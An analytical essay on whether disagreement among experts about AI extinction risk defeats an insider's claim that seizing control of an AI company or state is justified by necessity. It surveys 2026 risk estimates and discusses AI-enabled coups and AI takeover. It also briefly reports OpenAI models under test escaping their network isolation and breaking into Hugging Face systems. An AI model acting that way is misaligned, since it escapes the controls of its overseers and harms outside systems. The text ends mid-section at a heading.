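# Does expert disagreement about AI risk defeat a necessity claim for seizing control?

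## What is the argument for seizing control, and where does disagreement enter it?

At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, some employees think the technology may soon kill everyone, while colleagues who read the same papers and see the same test results think this very unlikely. Ordinary morality and many legal systems allow a person to break a rule in an emergency, when nothing less will avert something much worse. An insider, meaning someone who works at or leads one of these companies, might try to stretch that permission to cover seizing control of a company, a state or the course of AI development, by unlawful or coercive means and without the consent of those entitled to decide. The *necessity claim* is that seizing control was justified because nothing less would have prevented a far worse catastrophe. The case is hardest when the insider is sincere, well informed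 and has no particular appetite for power.

For most of history, no small group could hold a country against everyone else's will. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this could change. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do all of these people's work would make their cooperation unnecessary, and a handful of organisations, each led by a few people, already dominate AI development. Forethought counts the leaders of AI projects among the biggest risks, alongside heads of state and military officials, though its argument assumes AI much more capable than any that existed when the report was published.

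### The five premises

Some people have argued for a claim close to the necessity claim. In his essay *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) recalls meeting at least a dozen people who seriously said that the first company to build safe, general-purpose AI should shut down its rivals by force, because nobody else would. By Critch's account, they reasoned that the technology could cause human extinction, and that the first developer must stop other projects because one of them would probably build an unsafe version eventually if allowed to continue.

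That argument moves too quickly from danger to force. Spelled out in full, the case for seizing control needs five premises:

1. Catastrophe is likely if things go on as they are.
2. It is near, so slower remedies will come too late.
3. No lawful or milder course would prevent it.
4. Seizing control would prevent it.
5. Seizing control would do much less harm than it prevents.

The argument gets its respectability from two older ideas. One is the *necessity defence* in law, in which a defendant admits breaking the law but pleads that doing so avoided a greater harm. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke's *In Defence of Necessity* (2023) gives the example of someone who drives a badly injured person to hospital on an expired licence. The plea fails if a competent licensed driver was available.

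The other is its moral counterpart, the *lesser-evil justification*, which holds that a person may infringe other people's rights to prevent a much greater harm. The usual example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Uniacke points out that here too the justification disappears if the trolley has an emergency brake that nobody has pulled.

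Premises 3 and 5 are easy to confuse, and Uniacke devotes much of the paper to distinguishing them. Suppose children are suffering from the heat in a locked car and a passer-by smashes the window with somebody's valuable antique war club. The damage is proportionate because the children matter far more than the club. But if a brick within reach would have worked as well, using the club was unnecessary and therefore wrong. An act can also be necessary but disproportionate. In the English case of Dudley and Stephens (1884), two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate the cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would not otherwise have lived until rescue came, but the court still refused to call the killing the lesser evil.

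The size of the stakes therefore supports only part of the insider's argument. Human extinction would outweigh almost any harm a seizure of control could do, which helps with premise 5, but it doesn't show that the milder options have run out. The insider's best reply also comes from Uniacke's example. The passer-by may have a screwdriver to hand, but a screwdriver is a poor tool for toughened glass and time is short. Legislation, public warning and international agreement might likewise be too weak or too slow. Judging whether they are is mostly a matter of forecasting what governments and rival companies will do, and informed people disagree about forecasts of that kind.

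Critch objects to premise 3. He accepts that the technology could cause extinction and, with one change of wording, that unchecked projects would probably reach that point. He rejects the conclusion because, long before force came into question, a company could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and those outsiders could then help regulate everyone. One reader commented on the essay that people drawn to forcible action imagine a world much like the present one, where they are worried, most other organisations aren't, and they can't persuade anyone. The reader called this the biggest crux, which seems right. Someone can therefore share all of the insider's alarm and still think the necessity claim is false.

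The last two premises also have doubters. Forethought points out that people who seized power with AI systems that only appeared loyal might hold it briefly before the systems took it from them. The seizure would then have caused a version of the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, and premise 4 would be false. On premise 5, the report's list of possible consequences includes atrocities, rule without any natural end, and one country's new leaders dominating the rest of the world. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of AI in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, behind AI systems taking over by themselves. The insider is therefore proposing to use the second danger to prevent the first.

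### Insider A and colleague B

Suppose two people at the same company have the same evidence. Insider A puts the chance of catastrophe within five years at 50%, and colleague B puts it at 1%. The figures are invented to give the disagreement a definite size.

These numbers are *credences*, which are degrees of confidence in a claim, expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. A's credence is 0.5 and B's is 0.01. Neither believes outright that the catastrophe will happen, and B does not rule it out. They disagree in the sense that their credences differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes this use of the word as slightly artificial, but it suits this case well. B's position is also less reassuring than it sounds, since a one in a hundred chance of everyone dying within five years would be considered unacceptable in any other industry.

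The gap carries through the rest of the argument. Suppose, purely for illustration, that A and B agree on premises 3 and 4: if a catastrophe is on its way, there is an 80% chance that no milder course would stop it, and if none would, an 80% chance that seizing control would. Then the probability that a seizure would avert a catastrophe that nothing milder could avert is, for A,

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

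and for B,

$$0.01 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.0064.$$

Even by A's estimates, then, the odds are about two to one against the seizure achieving its purpose, and by B's they are more than 150 to one. Both would still have to weigh those chances against the harm the seizure would do whether or not it achieved that purpose.

B's view matters to A because B is, by assumption, an *epistemic peer*, someone about as well informed as A and as likely to be right on this question. One peer may have thought about the problem for longer while the other has fewer biases, as long as the differences roughly cancel out. It is harder to tell whether real colleagues meet this standard.

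B's 1% gives A some evidence about the question itself, and also evidence about how reliably A has judged it. Philosophers call the second kind *higher-order evidence*. David Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines a medical resident who has just diagnosed a patient and prescribed drugs when a nurse mentions that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. The lack of sleep has no bearing on what is wrong with the patient, but it matters a good deal to whether the resident should trust the diagnosis. Christensen treats disagreement between peers as providing both kinds of evidence. If two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill and get different answers, each friend's answer gives the other some evidence about the bill, but it is also strong evidence that one of them has made a mistake, and nothing in their records suggests which one.

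A *defeater* is a consideration that removes the justification a belief or an act would otherwise have. The idea probably came into the theory of knowledge from law and ethics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the language of defeat for contracts, which may have every required element and still be void because of fraud. So it is reasonable to ask what might defeat the justification for an act as well as for a belief.

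Defeaters of beliefs come in two main kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. For example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and then the farmer tells her that there are no sheep there. An *undercutting* defeater only removes the reason for the belief. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red and then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The visitor has lost the reason for thinking the widgets are red, but has no reason to think they are some other colour.

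Higher-order evidence resembles the lamps more than the farmer, though the likeness is imperfect. The lamps leave the visitor's powers of reasoning alone. Someone who took the widgets to be red drew a sensible conclusion from what was then in view. The sleepless resident has to wonder whether the symptoms ever supported the diagnosis in the first place. (Some philosophers deny that doubts of this sort should change one's view of the original question at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* records.)

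If B produced a new experimental result showing that the systems are safer than A had supposed, A would have a reason to think the catastrophe less likely. But if B only weighs the same evidence differently, much of what A gains is a reason to distrust A's own weighing. A reason to distrust an estimate of 50% does not justify an estimate of 1%, so A might end up much less sure how great the danger is without being much reassured.

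Disagreement also supports part of the insider's argument. If most of A's colleagues, and most of the people with authority over them, think as B does, A has less reason to be sure of premise 1 but more reason to accept premise 3. The catastrophe looks less probable, but so does a lawful way of stopping it, because people who put the danger at 1% are unlikely to vote for drastic precautions.

### Three things disagreement might defeat

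The disagreement most obviously challenges A's belief. May A keep a credence of 0.5 after learning that B's is 0.01? This question is only about evidence, and it would be the same even if A had no power to act.

A's justification for acting is distinct from A's justification for the belief, although undermining the belief can also undermine the justification for acting. In a variant of his argument, Christensen describes a doctor who works out a drug dose for a critically ill patient and then learns that someone may have slipped her a substance that severely impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. He suggests that she should not write the prescription until somebody else has checked it, and that she has this duty because her confidence ought to have fallen. She should get the second opinion even if she was immune to the substance and got the dose exactly right.

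But disagreement can defeat A's original belief without defeating the justification for acting. If B's doubts lower A's credence from 50% to 20%, a one in five chance of everyone dying might still justify a great deal. A might also reasonably stay at 50% but lose the justification because a colleague has shown that regulators would step in if somebody gave them the facts, which removes premise 3. Or A's credence might be reasonable for A to hold but not enough to justify coercing other people, if coercion requires evidence that would satisfy others as well as A.

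A defender of the necessity claim will want to stress another difference between belief and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on disagreement describes a doctor whose colleagues cannot say whether surgery or continued medication would be better for a patient. She can suspend judgement on that question, but continuing to deliberate is in effect choosing against surgery. A is in the same position, because waiting is also a choice, and it may be fatal if A is right. The comparison is limited, though, because the doctor, unlike A, is entitled to take either option.

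That limit concerns A's right to decide for others, which A can lack even when nothing is wrong with A's belief or reasons. A surgeon may know that an operation would save a patient's life and still have no right to perform it on a competent adult who refuses. Davidson hints at the same distinction when he calls coups bad "from a process perspective in terms of justice" and also bad for how a country is governed afterwards. Bad government afterwards is a harm, so it can count under premise 5. The complaint about process would remain even if the new rulers governed well, and it is much less clear that anyone can weigh it against harms.

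In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026 as head of the AI company Anthropic, Dario Amodei names AI companies among those who might misuse AI to take power, and observes that they lack the legitimacy of a state. Fortune (2026) reported that he has described the concentration of power in a few AI company leaders as having happened "almost overnight, almost by accident." Nobody chose A to settle the matter for everyone else. B's disagreement therefore matters both as a check on A's reasoning and because B is one of the people A would be coercing, based on an estimate that B has considered and rejected.

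The insider can answer that lesser-evil cases override people's rights without a vote. The passer-by with the war club, for example, does not look for its owner before breaking the window. Much of the dispute is over whether a permission to break a car window can extend to seizing control of a government. An institution can also have the right to make a decision without having good reasons for it. A parliament may have every right to set AI policy even if it sets it badly, on poor evidence.

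Disagreement could undermine A's 50% credence, A's justification for acting, or A's right to decide. If A has to give up the 50%, the necessity claim can still hold, provided that some lower credence would be enough. If A is no longer justified in acting, the claim fails, because that justification is what it asserts. The claim also fails if A has no right to decide, unless stakes as high as extinction can make up for the lack of that right.

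## How much do informed people disagree about AI catastrophe?

Insider A and colleague B are imaginary, but during 2026 real people at the AI companies published warnings, and a few gave numerical estimates. The highest estimate in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the other end, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of that gap exists because people were answering different questions, but a good deal of it remains after accounting for this.

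### The warnings from inside the companies

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that this was "not a marketing stunt." Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to attribute his warning to a wish to raise the company's value.

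But by Coxon's own account, people with much the same technical knowledge viewed the danger quite differently at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because no rival would behave as responsibly. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes."

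Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him in public. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how to oversee AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, sceptics at the company are more likely to be junior, but this is one person's impression and not based on a count.

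Two people with senior roles at OpenAI issued warnings in the same week. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work and had just joined its board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without better alignment, and said that most people could then die.

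Of these five people, only Hubinger gave a probability, and his minimum is well below insider A's 50%. A 10% chance over ten years, with the danger spread evenly, comes to about 5% over five years:

$$1-\sqrt{1-0.10}\approx 0.051.$$

Hubinger said *more than* 10%, so his own five-year figure may be higher. It may also be lower, if he expects most of the danger late in the decade. At its minimum, his warning, the most widely quoted of 2026, is about five times colleague B's estimate and a tenth of insider A's. An insider at 50% may therefore disagree with Hubinger as well as with the sceptics.

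Many more employees had already signed a petition in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. An early copy had 1,171 names, and Nolan put the number above 1,300 by September. The signatories included Pachocki, Dario Amodei, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. The petition warns that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but it gives no probability and does not mention extinction.

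The signatories' individual comments also differ considerably in tone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote only that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about how they introduce it. Colleague B could have signed this letter and still put the risk of catastrophe at 1%.

### Who thinks the danger is small?

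Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, responded to the September statements within days. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he put the probability of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing", but he thought other AI disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, were worth debating.

Lambert disagrees with the insiders mainly about *recursive self-improvement*, the idea that AI systems will take over building better AI systems and that progress will then outrun human control. He expects much smaller returns from this than they do. He argues that people still have to build the models and decide how to allocate an organisation's resources, and that systems that are superhuman at mathematics and software engineering are still badly limited in intuition and creativity, which more automated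 research won't necessarily fix. He admits that many of the people he disagrees with have forecast AI's abilities better than he has. He also accepts that a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure they are a majority, and he thinks life inside the labs distorts their judgement. If he is right about that distortion, they may not be his peers on this question.

Published low estimates from people who work at the leading companies today are very hard to find. The best-known one is from a 2023 post, cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), in which LeCun put the risk below 1%. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, but he has since left and founded his own company.

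The silence doesn't show that sceptical colleagues are rare. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has little reason to publish an estimate of it, and the post would be awkward to write while senior colleagues are petitioning for ways to slow down. Marks may also be right that the people who know most are mostly worried. Outsiders can't tell how common colleague B's view is inside the companies, and an insider who claims to know is relying largely on private conversations.

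Some critics of the September warnings offered no number of their own. Coxon had said that a security breach in July helped prompt him to speak out. In that breach, OpenAI models undergoing a test got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits, who described such incidents as security failures that better practice could address. Dinaburg would not predict the future.

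Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, calls such figures a wild guess. Whether these estimates mean anything is a separate dispute from how high they should be, so people who refuse to estimate the danger shouldn't be counted as supporters of colleague B's 1%.

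### Who answered the surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In its 2022 survey, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The much larger 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading journals or conferences. The 1,321 who answered a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median answer of 5%. Their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

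*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports those numbers, from a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event nearly the same question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Small changes in wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but much of it probably reflects who chooses to attend a public event about AI and extinction.

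Critics made a similar complaint about the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main scientific association for AI, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined the invitation because many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already feared extinction. In its defence, AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that even if the least worried 5% of respondents had given up before the end and another 5% had skipped a question, the median answer would still be 5%. This is a good answer to the worry about people who abandoned the survey, but it doesn't cover people like Dietterich who never started. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly six out of seven did not take part.

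In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wrote to nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 responses, about three quarters of them from people at universities and research organisations. The team avoided asking for a probability of extinction because they thought such questions hide the uncertainty and variety of researchers' opinions. One of their questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and a further 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with the fear of extinction. About 11% named malicious use. This gives colleague B less support than it seems to, because someone can put extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

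Field surveyed 111 experts to find out why they disagree. Most were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship that also supported the survey. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements rather than giving probabilities, and their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, believing that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off if they misbehave. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

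These two clusters overlap. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Most respondents knew little or nothing about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like their own survival. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried may also read more about what worries them. Short readings about AI, some of them on its dangers, barely changed opinions.

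A survey from February 2026 covered a much more worried group. Its 59 respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, and agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The organisers cautioned that people who work on existential risk have usually already decided that it is serious. Even so, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and a quarter of respondents gave 14% or less.

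The newest figures on deaths come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who are people with a proven record of accurate prediction, how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. They answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

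| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median or stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date given | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2100 | 0.08% / 2% |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2100 | 1% / 10% |
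| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |

### How much of the disagreement is real?

Each of these groups answered a different question, and the questions differ most in what counts as a catastrophe. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another AI safety researcher, commenting on the same survey, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. The researcher mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction within the following three centuries about one time in four. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, so the same person could be quoted at 35% or 9%, depending on whether catastrophe means takeover or extinction.

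Forecasters make the same distinction for dangers in general. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that a catastrophe of any cause would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 9%. They put the chance of extinction at 1%, as the economist Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

The word "catastrophe" can also cover much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted a million deaths, about one in 8,000 people alive, or a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing that much harm within five years. Because the threshold is lower, this result isn't necessarily more alarming than Hubinger's view.

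Many estimates also depend on a condition that people leave out when quoting them. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that they were assuming AI would outperform humans at every task. Christiano's prediction that humanity will permanently lose control likewise applies only if somebody builds superintelligence without better alignment.

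In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's estimate is about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2030, and five times as high for 2100. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous each scenario is and still give very different overall estimates, because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't. This may be much of what divides Lambert from the insiders. Colleague B's estimate of 1% matches the median expert's figure for 2030 under rapid progress, but B's is for the death of everyone, while the expert's is for the death of a tenth of humanity. B is therefore not unusually complacent, and may well be more worried than the median expert.

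The disagreement that remains after these corrections is still large. The 59 safety leaders answered the same question and most knew the same arguments, yet their answers were up to 90 percentage points apart. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in the first forecasts from the panel that the institute still uses. Disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in those forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. The gap between A and B is therefore realistic, although few experts in the broader surveys give estimates close to A's 50% within five years.

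An insider making the necessity claim has to say which catastrophe the 50% refers to. If it includes permanent disempowerment, the number is easier to defend, but it becomes harder to defend premise 5, that seizing control would do much less harm than it prevents. A small group that took power and never gave it back would also permanently disempower nearly everyone. The insider could reply that rule by people is better than rule by machines, or that the seizure would be temporary, but would need to support either reply with an argument beyond these estimates.

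### Did anyone ask whether seizing control would help?

There seems to be no survey of expert opinion on whether seizing control would prevent a catastrophe. The published figures mostly concern premise 1, that catastrophe is likely, and premise 2, that it is near. Someone could accept Hubinger's estimate and still have no expert opinion to cite for the claim that seizing control would prevent the disaster.

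In the closest results, respondents treated seizures of power as a danger. Of the 59 safety leaders, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to take over, while the group leaned slightly, on average, towards less effort on takeover by AI systems themselves. A critic of the survey objected that the organisers' reading list had promoted the first topic, so the strength of that result is uncertain. Still, many of those who fear extinction most also fear what the insider is proposing. They could consistently make an exception for a seizure that prevented extinction, but nobody asked them.

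A Forecasting Research Institute survey provides some indirect evidence on premise 3, the claim that no lawful or milder course would work. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market. Governments are evidently able to intervene, though preventing a catastrophe would take much more than blocking one product. An insider who doubts that they will do enough can quote the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in September that the country could not pause because China would not.

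The insiders who gave the warnings have all used lawful means. Coxon resigned and urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs and spoke publicly, Christiano took a seat on OpenAI's board, and Pachocki called for binding rules as well as voluntary restraint. None of them appears to have claimed a right to do more. This is weak evidence about what they think is permissible, since most may never have considered seizing control and anyone who had would be unlikely to announce it. But they evidently thought lawful action was still worth trying, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3. The closest thing to a public claim that force is justified is still the argument Critch heard from at least a dozen people, none of whom he named.

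## Which colleagues' disagreement should count?

Insider A doesn't owe every colleague's opinion about extinction the same attention. If a colleague has never thought about the question, A has little reason to reconsider when they disagree. B's disagreement matters more because B is A's epistemic peer, but philosophers use that term in two senses, and a colleague can be a peer in only one of them.

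### Two meanings of "peer"

Croce's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* counts two people as peers if they have roughly equal access to the evidence and comparable intellectual resources, such as thoroughness, honesty and freedom from bias. In Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), A instead counts B as a peer on a claim if A thinks the two of them would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed about it.

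Suppose A and B have read the same reports and are equally clever and careful, which makes them peers by Croce's definition. They have disagreed 20 times about what the next AI model would be able to do, and A was right 15 times. A now has some reason to expect B to be the mistaken one about three times in four, so B is not A's peer in Elga's sense. People can also be peers in Elga's sense but not in Croce's. B may have read half as much as A but be better at judging how often alarming trends come to nothing, so that they do equally well overall. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, gives the example of a maths student who regularly makes two errors that cancel out and may score as well as one who reasons correctly.

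Elga's definition suits A's purposes better, since A wants to know how likely B is to have got the answer right. But it is hard to apply to extinction. If everyone is still alive in five years, that won't prove that 1% was a better estimate than 50%. A has to judge B by performance on related questions, and A and B may disagree about which questions are related.

A could also evade B's disagreement by respecting B in general but insisting that anybody who puts the risk at 1% must have made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which someone thinks Taylor is as likely as anyone to judge correctly whether the world is warming, but is 95% sure that Taylor would be wrong if Taylor denied it. Elga blocks this move by asking what A would think of B's chances of being right after setting aside A's own reasoning about the disputed question. Christensen, in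 *Disagreement as Evidence*, calls this sort of requirement *Independence*. It lets A discount B's view because B was tired or careless, but not simply because B said 1%.

The scarcity of exact peers doesn't help A either. Croce thinks it reasonable to treat someone of unknown standing much like a peer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point with an analogy to body weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but someone who can't tell which is heavier should act much as if they weighed the same.

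### When people disagree about everything at once

Setting aside one's own reasoning is easy in arithmetic. If two friends multiply 5,243,324 by 922 and get different answers, each can judge the other's skill from past calculations. Elga contrasts this with Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her own view of abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. She doesn't regard Beth as a peer on this subject, however clever and well informed Beth is.

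Arguments about AI are often tangled in this way. Suppose A expects AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, thinks nobody knows how to align them, and doubts that governments can react in time. B expects slower progress, thinks engineers will correct faults as they appear, and has more faith in regulators. If A thinks B is wrong about all three, then by Elga's argument A may discount B's 1%, and B may discount A's 50% for the same reason. Elga even accepts that if someone has been wrong often enough about related matters, their disagreement is a reason to become more confident.

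Ann could treat all the related questions as one big disagreement and ask whether Beth is her peer about that. Elga replies that setting all those questions aside would leave Ann too little to judge by. He points out that people can say what they think of Jennifer Lopez if they set aside what the tabloids report, but not if they set aside the belief that the Earth exists.

Disagreement over coercion resembles Ann and Beth's disagreement more than disagreement over timelines does. Suppose A thinks that saving enough lives can justify overriding anyone's rights, while another colleague thinks nobody may take power over people who haven't agreed to it, whatever the stakes. Each could try to assess how good the other is at ethics, but would have to rely on some ethical views to do so. On Elga's account, there may then be no definite answer to how much weight either should give the other's view.

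An obvious objection to Elga's argument is that it lets anyone dismiss their critics. A fanatic disagrees with outsiders about nearly everything, and could use it to ignore them all. Catherine Elgin argues in Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* that if Jack can dismiss Jill's opinion that easily, her disagreement gives him no reason to re-examine his own view or look for more evidence.

Elga answers that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. He is only asking how much the disagreement itself should count once the arguments have failed to persuade. He adds that few people agree with their own side about everything, so most would still have to defer to others much more than they do. Christensen doubts that judgments about a colleague's reliability are so completely bound up with the dispute. If Ann thinks Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments,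 and thinks these qualities are mainly what lead people to the truth, then Ann has a reason independent of the dispute to respect Beth's opinion.

How much this helps depends on who bears the burden of proof. One rule would require A to move toward B's view unless A has independent reason to think B is more likely to be wrong. Christensen points out that this rule would require people to move toward the view of anyone who challenged virtually all their beliefs at once, since they would have no independent reasons left to cite. He suggests instead that A should move only as far as there is strong independent reason to think B is likely to be right. A would have to move less under this rule, though B's intelligence and knowledge of the field would still carry some weight.

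Christensen's doubt seems stronger for AI than for abortion, because events settle parts of the AI dispute. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain date can be checked when that date arrives. Lambert admits that many of his opponents have forecast better than he has, which is evidence that both sides can accept and that favours A. No event has yet settled whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and it is hard to imagine one that would settle the ethics of coercion.

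Even if Elga is right, A can't dismiss everyone who disagrees. Some colleagues share most of A's views about timelines and alignment, so A has to count them as peers if anyone is. Candidates include Hubinger, whose minimum figure is well below A's, and the many safety leaders who want more work on preventing takeovers by people. Elga thinks that when a disagreement isn't very deep, each side has to give the other's view significant weight. Worried colleagues who reject seizing control may therefore be a bigger problem for A than B is.

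### Different premises need different experts

Elga notes that someone may be a peer in arithmetic but less than a peer on euthanasia. The necessity claim has five premises, and the same colleague is unlikely to be A's peer on all of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists five kinds of evidence that the philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks can help a novice identify an expert: the arguments each candidate gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and other experts' appraisals, the candidate's interests and biases, and past record. A does fairly well by these tests on the technical side of premise 1, that catastrophe is likely, because A knows how companies train AI models and what goes wrong with them. Judging premise 2, that the catastrophe is near, also requires a separate skill, forecasting.

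A has little advantage on the premises that follow. Whether lawful remedies would fail (premise 3) depends on how legislatures, regulators and foreign governments behave when they are frightened. Someone who has drafted emergency legislation probably knows more about this than anyone who trains models. Whether seizing control would work (premise 4) is partly technical, but it also depends on what happens to people who take power by force, such as whether their allies stay loyal and whether they ever hand it back. Historians and political scientists study these things. They could also help judge how much harm a seizure would do (premise 5), although comparing that harm with extinction takes moral judgement as well.

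B may be no better than A at any of this. If A says that Congress will never act and B says it will, both are amateurs disagreeing about politics. If A disagrees with a scholar of coups about how coups turn out, A is disagreeing with someone better placed to judge, not with a peer. Croce says that the worse-placed person should then generally adopt the better-placed person's view, although philosophers dispute whether that means deferring completely.

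A can reasonably answer the scholar that the historical record may be a poor guide if Forethought is right that AI could replace the people whose cooperation past coups needed. But this answer weakens the scholar's claim to expertise without strengthening A's. Elgin observes that two people who are equally ignorant of a subject can be peers, and that they should suspend belief. If nobody knows how an AI-enabled seizure of power would turn out, A should not be confident that it would prevent a catastrophe.

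### When ten colleagues count as one

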